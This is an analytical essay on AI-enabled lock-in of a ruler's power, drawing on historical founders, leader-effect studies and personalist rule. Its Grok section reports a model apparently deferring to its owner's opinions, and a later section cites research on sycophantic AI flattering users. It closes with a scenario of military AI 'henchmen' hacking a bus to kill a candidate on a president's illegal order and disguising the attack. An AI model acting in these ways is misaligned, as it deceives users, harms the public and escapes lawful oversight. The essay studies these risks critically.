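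Louis XIV of France left a will that limited the powers of the regent for his five-year-old heir. He died on 1 September 1715, and the next day the Parlement of Paris, a court, set the will aside and gave the regent full authority. In the winter of 1922–23, Lenin dictated notes urging his party to replace Stalin as general secretary. Party leaders discussed the notes after Lenin died but kept Stalin in the post.

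The Hongwu emperor, who founded China's Ming dynasty, abolished the post of chancellor in 1380, which he considered a threat to the throne. He left instructions that his descendants must not alter a word of his laws, and prescribed death for anyone who proposed bringing the chancellor back. No later Ming emperor formally restored the post. But the emperors needed somebody to coordinate the government, and over the following decades a group of grand secretaries took over much of the chancellor's work. One of Hongwu's sons also used a passage in the instructions to justify a rebellion, and in 1402 he took the throne from the grandson Hongwu had chosen as his successor.

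North Korea's 1998 constitution made Kim Il Sung president for eternity, four years after his death. In 2024 his grandson gave up the goal of reunification with South Korea, which Kim Il Sung had pursued all his life, and had a monument to it demolished.

Private founders' wishes have lasted longer, because courts enforce their wills. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left most of his fortune for a school for poor white orphan boys. The school kept to those terms for more than a century. It admitted its first black pupils in 1968, after a long legal fight, and its first girls in 1984. Outside enforcement preserved his terms until judges and trustees no longer accepted them.

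National constitutions usually have shorter lives. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that about half of those written since 1789 had ended within roughly two decades, a yearly risk of 3% to 4%. The American constitution has lasted much longer, partly because later generations could amend it. Their amendments removed some of what its drafters had agreed on, such as the protection of slavery.

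Deng had a similar purpose in China. According to Al Majalla, he divided the leading posts among different people and laid the groundwork for term limit and retirement rules. By 1993 Jiang Zemin held all the leading posts himself, and no independent body could stop Xi from later dropping the term limit and retirement rules.

AI could provide the enforcement that these founders lacked. An AI system that controlled the army could refuse to obey any heir who departed from the founder's record, and unlike Girard's trustees, it would not have to answer to a public whose views changed. Hongwu's grand secretaries could not have taken over forbidden work if the AI systems doing that work had checked each new arrangement against his purpose as well as his words.

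But the founder would want a system loyal only to him while he lived, and when he died it would have to switch to obeying a record of his instructions. Everyone around him would know that this was the best time to alter the record. The engineers who maintained the system might be able to do it, and so might an aide who hid the death and gave orders in his name. If the founder allowed his heirs to update the system, they could rewrite his instructions. If he shut them out, nobody could repair a mistake, and he would have to trust the developers completely, because a mistake could harm him while he was still alive.

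### Grok and Xi Jinping Thought

A leader's values could also spread through AI without a will or an army. If most people get their news, advice and first drafts from a few systems, the opinions built into those systems may influence what people think.

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving one. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched the web and Musk's posts on X for his stance, then answered "Israel". In a test reported by another user, it searched for Grok's own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom one *should* support, it ran a broader search and wrote a long comparison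 of both sides.

xAI's written instructions to the model did not mention Musk, and told it to look for sources representing all parties. Willison's best guess was that the model had learned who owned xAI and therefore used the owner's views when a question asked for its own. The company gave much the same explanation a few days later. It added an instruction that answers should not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A separate change, which Willison (2025) also describes, told the model not to trust other people's accounts of its identity and preferences.

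Musk does try to shape Grok's politics. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) describes his efforts to make it challenge what he considers the technology industry's "woke" orthodoxy. But the searches for his opinions were probably an accident, so a model can apparently come to defer to one powerful person without anyone telling it to.

The Grok case is weak evidence of lock-in. It rests on a few tests and concerns opinions rather than actions, and xAI responded within days by editing a few lines of text. Grok was also looking up Musk's current views, so if he had changed his mind, its answers would presumably have changed too. A system that locked in his values would keep applying the old ones.

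The Chinese example that attracted the most attention, a chatbot trained on Xi Jinping Thought, Xi's official doctrine, was more limited than its reputation suggests. A research institute under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced it in May 2024. The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology* reports that the doctrine was one of seven databases, and that the other six mostly concerned information technology. The institute built the chatbot for internal use, to outline reports, summarise information and translate. Table.Media (2024) also describes it as an administrative aid in which Xi's philosophy plays a secondary role.

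*ChatXiPT*, an article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that the regulator's magazine deleted its announcement after a few days. Bit Wise thinks foreign journalists made too much of the chatbot, because ordinary Chinese models already follow the party line. The law requires them to represent "core socialist values". This requirement matters more than one research tool because it applies to the products that the public uses. But it protects the party's line, which a new leader could change.

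A larger project followed in 2026. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that Xinhuanet, a company owned by China's state news agency, planned to spend more than 1.1 billion yuan (about $162 million) on an AI agent for studying and spreading Xi Jinping Thought. The agency launched it as Xinhua Yudian on 26 June. It teaches political theory, answers questions about the news, checks information and drafts articles. The agency's president said further training will emphasise political theory and mainstream values (Xinhua, 2026).

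Officials who write with such a tool might repeat Xi's phrases for decades, but that would not necessarily keep his policies in place. Mao Zedong Thought is still in the party's charter, even though China now has many private companies and billionaires. Bit Wise also cites a 2024 article in a Chinese government journal that complained that official documents written with AI were too general and ignored local conditions. Such documents can spread a leader's vocabulary without much effect on what officials do.

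A future general secretary could also retrain Yudian on his own doctrine much faster than he could re-educate millions of officials. AI makes values easy to copy, but whoever controls the systems can also replace those values easily. In July 2025, Donald Trump ordered American agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The next president could cancel that order as quickly as Trump cancelled Joe Biden's order on AI. Values in widely used systems are therefore likely to last only if somebody prevents new leaders from changing them.

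### Vague wishes and second thoughts

AI can preserve a leader's preferences only if they are definite enough. Xi's public remarks on AI are so general that they leave many questions unsettled even now. An AI system deciding in his name a century from now would face questions he had never thought about, and several answers might fit his record equally well. Its choice would depend on how its developers had trained it to fill the gaps, so it would preserve some of their preferences along with his.

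Leaders also change their minds. In 1956 and early 1957, Mao encouraged intellectuals to criticise the party. That summer, he began a campaign that punished more than half a million people as "rightists", many of them for criticism he had invited. An AI system trained on his speeches up to the spring of 1957 might have protected the critics.

A leader could keep the right to amend the record of his preferences, but then anyone who deceived him, stole his credentials or took advantage of his failing mind could change it too. Few rulers would agree to be bound for life by their earlier preferences, so most would probably keep the right until they died. The system would then preserve the wishes of a very old man who had perhaps heard little but flattery for years. A court can examine whether the person who signed a disputed will was of sound mind, but under personalist rule nobody would have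 the authority to question the leader's competence.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI would preserve what a leader really wanted, but weaker reasons to doubt lock-in. A system that followed a wrong interpretation of its founder's wishes could be just as hard to remove as one that followed the right one, and the people living under it might be worse off.

### Shared flaws and foreign rivals

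Keeping many copies of an AI system protects it only against faults that affect one copy at a time. If the developers made a mistake in training the original, every copy has the same mistake, and comparing them will not reveal it. If random damage alone had a 0.03% chance each year of ruining the founder's record, the record would have a 97% chance of surviving for a century. A further 0.5% yearly chance that a shared flaw makes the whole system fail would reduce that to 59%.

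A ruler could reduce the danger of shared flaws by using several systems with different designs. But they would be more likely than identical systems to disagree about what he would have wanted, so he would have to give one of them the final say or let people settle the dispute. All of them would need chips, electricity and repairs for as long as the arrangement lasted.

Foreign rivals are probably a bigger obstacle for a ruler who controls only one country. They could attack him, shelter his engineers, or overtake an economy whose policies cannot change. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that he put the chance of a world totalitarian government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand at 5%, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. In the chapter itself, he lowered the figure to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25%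 if only one country remains. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. None of these numbers deserves much confidence, but the gap between 0.1% and 25% shows how much Caplan's estimate depends on whether rival countries survive.

For now, China and the United States each prevent the other from dominating the world. A large enough lead in AI could end that, and so could a deal in which each government agreed to leave the other's rulers alone. Nuclear weapons already make some regimes too dangerous to invade, and an automated army could make them very hard to overthrow from within. North Korea has lasted for decades beside a much richer and freer neighbour. Its rulers have accepted poverty in order to keep control, but rulers with advanced AI might be able to keep control without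 as much poverty.

Caplan also warned that turning to world government to manage catastrophic risks might make totalitarianism more likely. His warning applies to proposals for one international body with sole control of advanced AI. Such a body could stop a national leader from making his preferences permanent, but whoever captured it would have no foreign rivals. A safer design would require several governments to approve any major use of the systems and let each of them inspect how the systems are trained.

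## Does it matter which individual is in charge?

Making one leader's preferences permanent would change little if other leaders would have governed in much the same way. A leader effect is the difference in outcomes caused by having one leader rather than another under the same regime. Economists have mostly measured leader effects on growth, because growth figures exist for almost every country. They have found that leaders matter on average and that the evidence is clearest in dictatorships, but they can rarely tell which leaders made a difference.

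### When leaders die by chance

Comparing growth under different leaders is misleading, because growth also affects who leads. Voters tend to remove presidents during recessions, and coups are less common when the economy is doing well. A country in crisis may turn to an outsider it would normally reject. If the economy then recovers, the outsider may deserve the credit or may just have taken over at the lowest point.

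*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so a lasting change in growth afterwards is better evidence that the leader mattered. Of 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. The study excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since political trouble can prompt an assassination, and had usable growth figures for 57 of the rest.

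Growth changed sharply after some of the deaths. China's economy grew by an average of 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4% a year. But growth also varies for other reasons, so Jones and Olken tested whether the changes across all 57 deaths were larger than chance would produce.

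For each death, they subtracted average growth in the five years before from average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Call the result d. If yearly growth varies randomly with standard deviation σ, then d has a variance of 2σ²/5 even when leaders make no difference. The test statistic J is the average, over all the deaths, of

d² / (2σ²/5)

J should be about 1 if leaders don't matter. It came out at 1.31. Assuming that a leader's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's, the standard deviation of leader effects is

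θ = σ √((J − 1)/5)

In these countries σ was about 6 percentage points, which makes θ about 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. As a check, Jones and Olken repeated the test with the deaths dated five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared.

The result came almost entirely from autocracies. J was 1.62 for the 29 autocrats, which implies a θ of 2.1 points, and 1.00 for the 22 democratic leaders, exactly what chance predicts. Among the autocrats, Jones and Olken found a strong effect in nine regimes without political parties but could not detect one in 15 regimes with them.

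That last comparison is weak evidence that China's ruling party makes its leader less important, because the groups are tiny and Mao had a party too. The data also fit the two countries badly. Jones and Olken count Deng Xiaoping as China's leader until he died in 1997, long after Jiang Zemin had taken over the party. The only American president on their list of deaths, Franklin Roosevelt, died before the growth figures begin.

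### Skill, luck and selection

In *Leadership or luck?* (2021), Berry and Fowler used every change of leader, not only those caused by death. They measured how much of the variation in a country's growth its leaders seemed to explain. Then they shuffled the order of the leaders, keeping each one's years together, and measured it again.

Suppose a country grows by 5%, 5% and 1% in three years, with leader A in charge for the first two and leader B for the third. Each leader's average matches growth in every year of their term, so the leaders explain all of the variation. If growth had been the same but B had led first, A's two years would have had growth of 5% and 1%, and the leaders would explain only 25% of the variation. A close fit in one country could be luck, but luck is an unlikely explanation if the true order of leaders explains more of the variation than shuffled orders do across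 many countries.

In data from 1876 to 2010, only three of 1,000 shuffles fitted better than the true order. The implied leader effect was again about 1.5 percentage points. It was about 1.5 points in countries that had switched between autocracy and democracy and about 2 points in countries that were always autocracies, although the result for those autocracies was only borderline significant. Berry and Fowler found little sign of an effect in countries that were always democracies.

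They suggest that democracies may simply choose leaders who are more alike. If elections only filter out most unusual candidates, key-person risk could still be serious, because one who wins may face few limits. Institutions that constrain whoever holds office would limit the damage such a president could do.

Growth is also a poor measure of some kinds of power. Berry and Fowler could not detect an effect of American governors on their states' incomes or employment. But governors did affect state revenue, federal aid and property crime, which they influence more directly. Similarly, a president who has little effect on growth could still have a large effect on how the armed forces use AI.

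Berry and Fowler also found little evidence that chief executives affect the performance of large American companies. Most of those executives answered to boards that could dismiss them, so the finding may not apply to Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk.

Telling which leaders were good takes more than knowing that leaders matter in general. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated each leader's contribution to economic growth, much as education researchers judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. Because a few good years may be luck, they moved each estimate closer to the average, typically dividing the gap by six. A leader whose country grew three percentage points faster than normal would get credit for about half a point.

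Of 650 leaders who had served at least three years, only about 45 had an effect on economic growth that Easterly and Pennings could distinguish from zero. Autocrats were no more likely than democrats to be among them. Autocrats did seem to vary more in quality, but growth in autocracies is so erratic that individual effects are hard to detect. Seretse Khama of Botswana had the largest positive effect. Raoul Cédras of Haiti, whose coup led foreign governments to impose crippling sanctions, had the most significant negative one.

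These findings are compatible with Jones and Olken, but they are a good reason to doubt that a growth record proves a particular ruler's wisdom. In simulations, a leader's average growth rate was a worse guide to the leader's quality than assuming that all leaders were equally good.

### Does personalist rule slow growth?

Leader effects can be good or bad, so they do not show whether concentrating power helps or harms a country on average. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared democracies, institutionalised autocracies and personalist autocracies between 1960 and 2010. The personalist group includes regimes run by a small elite as well as those dominated by one person. In the raw figures, democracies grew by 2.4% a year, institutionalised autocracies by 2.31% and personalist ones by 1.37%. A country that grows one percentage point faster for fifty years ends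 up about 64% richer than it otherwise would have been.

Personalist countries may differ from others in many ways, so Blattman and colleagues compared each country with itself as its regime changed. They adjusted for worldwide shocks and for the country's income over the previous four years, because regimes often change during a slump. They repeated the analysis with six measures of personalist rule. The table gives the estimated difference in income per person, relative to institutionalised autocracies, in the first year.

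| Measure of personalist rule | Difference in income | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's control of offices and freedom from party and army | −1.0% or −1.1%, depending on the list of autocracies | Yes |
| Few other bodies able to veto policy | −0.9% | Yes |
| Regime labelled as personalist | −0.6% | No |
| The eight-item personalism index | +0.1% | No |
| Weak formal constraints on the executive | +0.1% | No |
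| V-Dem's rating of presidential power | +0.2% | No |

Only two of the six measures show a clear penalty for personalist autocracy, and the index researchers use most often to study personalism is not one of them. The measures also often disagree about which regimes are personalist, and they classify Mao's China differently. Autocracy showed a clear penalty only on measures where personalist autocracy did. Blattman and colleagues found no reliable difference between institutionalised autocracies and democracies.

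Removing one country at a time, excluding planned economies or accounting for how long the leader had ruled changed the results little. Using other sources of income data made more difference. With some of them, the growth penalty for regimes labelled as personalist became significant, and with a few, V-Dem's measure showed personalist regimes doing better. Reading the penalty as an effect of personalist rule also requires assuming that nothing else, such as a brewing civil war, both concentrated power and slowed growth.

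The likely causes are also uncertain. With the first measure in the table, personalist regimes had less private investment and more riots. With the second, they had fewer children in school, higher child mortality and more civil war. Low investment makes sense if business owners fear that nobody could stop the ruler from seizing their property, and Jack Ma's experience would not reassure them.

### Repression and war

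*Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) found that repression increases as a dictator gains personal power. A ruler with no colleagues to restrain him can order more arrests, and he has more reason to do so if he is frightened. But repression could also increase a ruler's personal power, since he can take more once he has jailed his critics. The measures of repression and personal power also overlap, because jailing or killing officers without a fair trial is one of the eight indicators of personalism.

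In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that insiders in some dictatorships can punish a leader for a foolish war. Civilian insiders tend to be wary of using force, while military officers are readier to support it. Under personalist rule, no insider can reliably restrain or remove a belligerent leader. Personalist rulers have also often reached power through violence, which may make them more willing to use it again. Weeks found that civilian regimes with effective insiders started conflicts no more often than democracies, while personalist regimes and military juntas started them more often.

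Argentina's junta, for example, forced out Leopoldo Galtieri within days of losing the Falklands War in June 1982. Saddam Hussein fought Iran for eight years and gained almost nothing, then invaded Kuwait and lost, yet he remained in power for another twelve years.

Weeks's result is mainly about regimes rather than individual leaders. If any ruler without colleagues to fear is more likely to start a war, replacing Saddam with another unchecked ruler might not have helped much. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in conflict after leaders died, which fits this reading, but wars are so rare that their test could easily have missed a change. The regime may also not be the only cause, since a revolution, for example, can bring to power someone who is both unchecked and unusually willing to take risks.

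### Loyal aides and bad news

Personalist rulers may also decide badly because of the people around them. Democracy Digest's *The new dictators* summarises an argument by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright that such rulers push competent people aside because they see them as threats. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain that this can be rational, because an able adviser is better at judging whether a plot would succeed and is therefore more dangerous to employ.

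Suppose a ruler is choosing a general for a war. An able general has a 10% chance of overthrowing the ruler before the war and, if he doesn't, an 80% chance of winning it. A mediocre one has a 50% chance of winning and would never betray the ruler. If a defeat has a 20% chance of removing the ruler from power, his risk of losing power is 13.6% with the able general and 10% with the mediocre one, so the mediocre one is safer. If that chance is 60%, the risks are 20.8% and 30%, and the able one is safer. The numbers are invented to illustrate why a ruler who can survive failure has less reason to value ability.

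Xi Jinping may have made a similar choice when he kept General Zhang Shengmin, who has no background in operations, on the military commission. An American president who can dismiss commissioners at will faces some of the same temptation, although failure hurts him more if voters punish his party.

Even able advisers are of little use if they are afraid to speak. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they think, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. In 1959, when local officials were reporting harvests far larger than the real ones, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised Mao's economic campaign in a private letter. Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign, and the resulting famine killed tens of millions of people. Three days before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin humiliated his foreign intelligence chief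 on television for hesitating over a question. Officials who saw this would have been reluctant to tell Putin that Ukraine might fight back.

Blattman and colleagues list both problems among the possible reasons for slow growth under personalist rule but do not test either. The examples are persuasive, but people remember disasters better than the times when a dictator's aides warned him and he listened. Democratic leaders also hear what they want to hear, but they have a harder time silencing newspapers and opposition parties that disagree.

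### Would an AI adviser tell the truth?

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 article in *Foreign Affairs*, that AI can worsen the information a dictator receives, even though an AI adviser has no career to protect. AI learns from data, and in a dictatorship fear and censorship distort the data. If people are afraid to complain, a system trained on what they say will wrongly indicate that they are content. The ruler trusts the result because it looks scientific, and he acts on it. His critics then become more careful, which makes the next round of data worse. Democracies have elections and a free press to interrupt this cycle, though Farrell and colleagues worried that AI could damage those too.

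Later evidence supports part of the argument. The political scientist Eddie Yang found that AI trained to identify posts for Chinese censors became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression removed information from its training data. Accuracy fell most in crises, when people began to say what they really thought. But data from freer countries improved the system, so a ruler might reduce the problem by importing such data.

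AI can also use data that doesn't pass through frightened officials. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of night-time lights and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their annual growth by about a third. A ruler could use the same method to catch provincial officials who inflate their results. The 2022 article was mostly about systems that find patterns in a government's own records, but today's language models are trained on vast amounts of foreign text and can explain why a report looks suspicious.

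AI systems can also flatter their users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five AI assistants and found that all of them tended to adjust their answers to match a user's stated opinions. One cause was training on human ratings, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models because it was too flattering. Developers can reduce the problem if they look for it. But a dictator's engineers would have as much to fear from giving him a system that told him his war was going badly as his generals would from telling him themselves.

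AI is therefore likely to help rulers more with some kinds of ignorance than with others. Xi could use it to find out which provinces were faking their figures, which he would want to know. He would be less likely to learn from it that his own policy had failed, unless he had asked for honest advice and still wanted it after hearing it. Independent experts could test whether the system slanted its answers, but under personalist rule they would need the ruler's permission.

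### What carries over to advanced AI

The evidence on economic growth suggests that leaders have larger effects where institutions are weaker. If so, how much an individual matters depends partly on the regime. If Trump or Xi escaped more of the limits on his power while in office, his character would matter more even if it didn't change.

Small samples can miss real effects, so finding an effect among 29 autocrats and none among 22 democrats does not prove that the two groups differ. A large leader effect can also be beneficial rather than harmful. Weak institutions allowed both Mao's policies and Deng's. People have to accept or resist a ruler before they know whether he will do good or harm, and Easterly and Pennings could seldom tell even afterwards.

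The growth data also end in 2000 or 2010, when even the least constrained autocrats still depended on other people to carry out their orders. If advanced AI removed much of that dependence, leader effects could become larger than any in the data, and the estimate of 2.1 percentage points would be a poor guide to the stakes.

But AI could also weaken the link between personalist rule and incompetence. A ruler who could get expert work from AI that obeyed him would no longer have to choose between able aides and aides who wouldn't threaten him. His country's economy might grow faster, and his army might fight better. His subjects might benefit in some ways, but this would remove one of the weaknesses that have made personalist rule less attractive and less durable.

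Jones and Olken detect a leader's influence by whether economic growth changes after the leader dies. This method would fail under lock-in, where AI systems keep enforcing a dead ruler's policies. Growth might not change, and the test would then find no leader effect even in the country where one person had mattered most.

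## Should trust rest on the regime, the individual or neither?

Leaders seem to matter most where institutions are weakest, and advanced AI could weaken the institutions around whoever commands it. Some people conclude that the leader's character matters more than which country he leads. Others trust a regime that can remove a bad leader. A third group would rather prevent anyone, in either country, from commanding so much AI that the outcome depends on his character.

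### The case for judging individuals

Suppose an AI system that obeys one person becomes able to defeat any army. Courts and voters could no longer stop that person, so his own wishes would matter much more than the rules under which he took office. He might be Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the head of an AI company, such as Elon Musk or Liang Wenfeng, and few of them would give up such power if voters asked. Possible leaders within each country differ from one another far more than the two countries differ on average. Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, for example, led the same party but governed very differently.

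Defenders of this view are often optimistic about what a secure ruler would do. Dictators jail critics mainly because they fear losing power, and a ruler with an invincible army would have little to fear from a protest. Advanced AI might also create so much wealth that he could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, so even a little kindness could let most people live well. The main task would then be to keep psychopaths out of power in every country.

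In online debates about AI, some people say they would rather see Musk, Sam Altman or Demis Hassabis in control than Xi. This preference is about four men, and people can hold it without wanting "America" to beat "China". Naming the men also avoids blaming a whole people for what its ruler does.

The evidence that a secure ruler would govern well is weak. Stalin had killed nearly all his rivals by 1940, yet he went on arresting people until he died in 1953. He may still have felt unsafe, since he had no army of obedient machines. But a ruler's fear depends on his beliefs as well as his real position, and rulers also persecute people out of revenge or conviction. Deng, often cited as a ruler who used great power fairly well, approved the crackdown on protesters in 1989. His economic reforms also served his own interests, because after Mao's disasters the party needed growth to stay in power.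 A ruler whose AI kept him in power with or without growth would not have that reason to govern well.

The person who ends up with unchecked power is also unlikely to be typical. If 1% of people were dangerously cruel, and they were ten times as likely as others to win power, about 9% of rulers would be dangerously cruel.

### Judging character from a distance

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, call people malevolent if they are extremely manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic. They argue that such people could do lasting harm if they controlled advanced AI, and that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all showed these traits. They concede that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in leaders who did good.

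The most dangerous people may be the hardest to identify. Much of the research on psychopaths studies prison inmates, who were often too impulsive to avoid arrest. Somebody equally callous but patient and charming may never see a psychiatrist or appear in court. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long. Winston Churchill later said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Harry Truman also thought that Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann allow that some of these remarks were diplomacy. Still, all three men had met the dictator they were judging, while few people who now judge Xi or Altman have met him.

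A 2009 US diplomatic cable, which WikiLeaks later published, reports the views of a professor who had known Xi since their late teens. The professor considered Xi exceptionally ambitious and pragmatic, and thought that ambition and "self-protection" drove him more than ideology did. He also correctly predicted that Xi would attack corruption if he became leader. Other predictions were much less accurate. In January 2013, the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof forecast that Xi would probably loosen political control and that the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo would go free, but Liu died in custody in 2017.

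Even an accurate portrait of a leader may leave out how he would treat people he no longer needed, which matters most here. Analysts have described Xi as dominant, conscientious and willing to take risks, but those traits only describe how he pursues his aims.

A leader's record in power is better evidence. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (Tomás B., 2025) asked readers of the online forum LessWrong to compare the Chinese Communist Party and the US government. In reply, Jackson Wagner called Xi a "mixed bag", crediting him with campaigns against poverty and inequality but faulting him for repression in Hong Kong, Tibet and especially Xinjiang. Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election counts heavily against him by the same test. Altman, Musk and Hassabis have never commanded an army or a police force, so they have no comparable record to weigh against Xi's bad one.

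Althaus and Baumann would like psychologists to develop tests of malevolence that a clever person cannot fake. Questionnaires are easy to cheat. Reports from former colleagues are harder to manipulate, and brain scans might one day show whether somebody enjoys other people's pain. Many of the people flagged by even a good test would not be malevolent, because few candidates are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and the test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 67 people, of whom only 18 would be malevolent. Only two of the 933 who passed would be malevolent, so the test would still be useful to a party or company with plenty of candidates.

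Governments could also misuse such a test by declaring their opponents psychopaths. Under personalist rule, nobody could make the ruler take it. Althaus and Baumann accept that even if most people had recognised early on what Hitler, Stalin and Mao were like, it might not have helped.

### Does power change people?

A correct judgement of somebody's character may also become outdated once he has power. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let volunteers divide real money between themselves and their followers. Those with more followers and more freedom to choose were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. People who had scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but this did not protect them from the effect of power. The sums were small and the games short, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how a head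 of state would behave.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether power changed a leader or revealed what he was already like. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2019 for ending a long conflict with Eritrea. Just over a year later, his army was fighting in the Tigray region, in one of the deadliest wars of this century. The Nobel committee may have misjudged him, or he may have responded to a crisis it could not foresee. Either way, what people knew about him in 2019 was a poor guide to what he would do.

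Age makes a leader's character harder to judge. Xi was 59 when he became party leader and would be 79 at the end of a fourth term. Anyone who trusted him with advanced AI would have to predict how he would behave in old age, after decades of people deferring to him. Character may therefore matter a great deal and still be a poor basis for trust, because nobody can assess it reliably.

### The case for trusting the regime

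A regime with good institutions can work even if nobody knows in advance which leaders will be good. It can filter out some dangerous candidates, expose leaders' mistakes and replace leaders who turn out badly. In the LessWrong discussion, Erich Grunewald argued that if China led in AI, censorship would make the world less likely to learn of reckless decisions or early accidents. He added that American voters, courts, journalists and non-profits could discourage such decisions or resist an attempt to concentrate power.

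Althaus and Baumann think democracies probably choose more trustworthy leaders than dictatorships do. Revolutions and unstable politics favour the ruthless, because people reluctant to betray or kill are at a disadvantage. But elections can also reward manipulation, whereas a lottery would pick malevolent leaders only as often as malevolent people occur in the population.

LessWrong readers disagreed about how much the voting system matters. JenniferRM argued that nobody like Trump would win if Americans ranked the candidates and officials counted the rankings properly. Alexander Howell replied that the United States and Britain had succeeded under the existing system, and that the Nazis came to power under proportional representation.

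A broader argument for democracy is that free societies are better at discovering their own moral mistakes. Campaigners against slavery, and later for women's rights, could publish and organise before most people agreed with them. If one government shaped the very long-term future, its ability to recognise such mistakes could matter more than how kind its current policies are. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's heritage and has become one of Asia's freest democracies, which suggests that the regime makes the difference rather than Chinese culture.

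But American institutions mainly protect people who can vote. In 1965 and 1966 the United States supported the Indonesian army while soldiers and militias killed at least 500,000 people accused of being communists. Few American politicians faced any consequences for it. An Indonesian might reasonably doubt that American elections would protect her from an American president with advanced AI. A Chinese engineer who grew up in a village without electricity might feel that the Communist Party had served him well. Both examples weaken the idea that a democracy's checks would protect everyone its AI affected, though neither shows that China's institutions restrain its leader better.

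### Average leaders and terrible leaders

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the arguments about individuals and regimes fit together. Suppose we could score leaders on how well they would use great power. The scores in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, with an average of 55 in country A and 45 in country B.

A random leader from A then scores 10 points higher on average than one from B, and the difference has a standard deviation of √(20² + 20²), or about 28. The leader from A is better about 64% of the time. Differences within the countries account for 94% of the variation in scores, so people who favor judging individuals are right that we can infer little about a particular leader from the country.

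The regime is a better guide to the risk of a terrible leader. If a score below 15 means catastrophe, 2.3% of A's leaders and 6.7% of B's would be catastrophic, so a modest difference in the average almost triples the risk. Now suppose that a country can, one time only, replace a leader who scores below 40 with another chosen at random from its own candidates.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
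| Average score without replacement | 55 | 45 |
| Average score with replacement | 61 | 53 |
| Chance of a leader below 15 without replacement | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Chance of a leader below 15 with replacement | 0.5% | 2.7% |

The power to replace a bad leader is worth almost as much to B as having A's better candidates. But if voters in A have to wait four years before they can replace a bad leader, the average over eight years is 58 rather than 61.

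Replacement also has to work against the worst leaders, who have the most to lose by leaving. Suppose that in A everyone below 15 stays in office, while those between 15 and 40 still lose it. The average is still about 60, but the chance of having a leader below 15 is now 2.7%, slightly higher than with no replacement, because every replacement is another chance to pick one. Over 20 successive leaders, the chance that at least one scores below 15 is 37% in A and 75% in B. If AI allowed the first such leader to stay for good, even the better regime would have a serious chance of failing within a century or two.

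### Checks that might not last

Afterimage, another reader of Tomás B., thought the best argument for American leadership was that somebody more ethical would replace Trump within four years. But if advanced AI arrives before January 2029, Trump will still be in office, and the quality of the average American president will be of little help. Congress and the courts would still matter, but only if they could act before AI made the president independent of them.

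Sanyer, also writing on LessWrong, argued that whichever group controlled a vastly superhuman AI would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in its country. Democratic checks would then fail, even if citizens had done nothing to weaken them. This is more plausible if, as some economists think, Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century partly because they feared revolution. AI systems that could replace soldiers and striking workers would remove much of that fear, and later elites might see no reason to keep sharing power.

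That theory explains only some of the history, and people who have the vote may defend it for other reasons. The worst case also requires one group to get far ahead of everyone else, and several American companies now have models of similar ability. Still, trusting the American regime means assuming it will keep its checks during the period when AI makes them easiest to remove. Building some of those checks into the AI systems and the rules for using them would be safer.

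### AI that follows the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should be loyal to their users only within the law. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would cause trouble for their boss. In one scenario, set in 2032, a president fears losing an election and secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse such an order, but AI henchmen would obey if the president seemed likely to get away with it.

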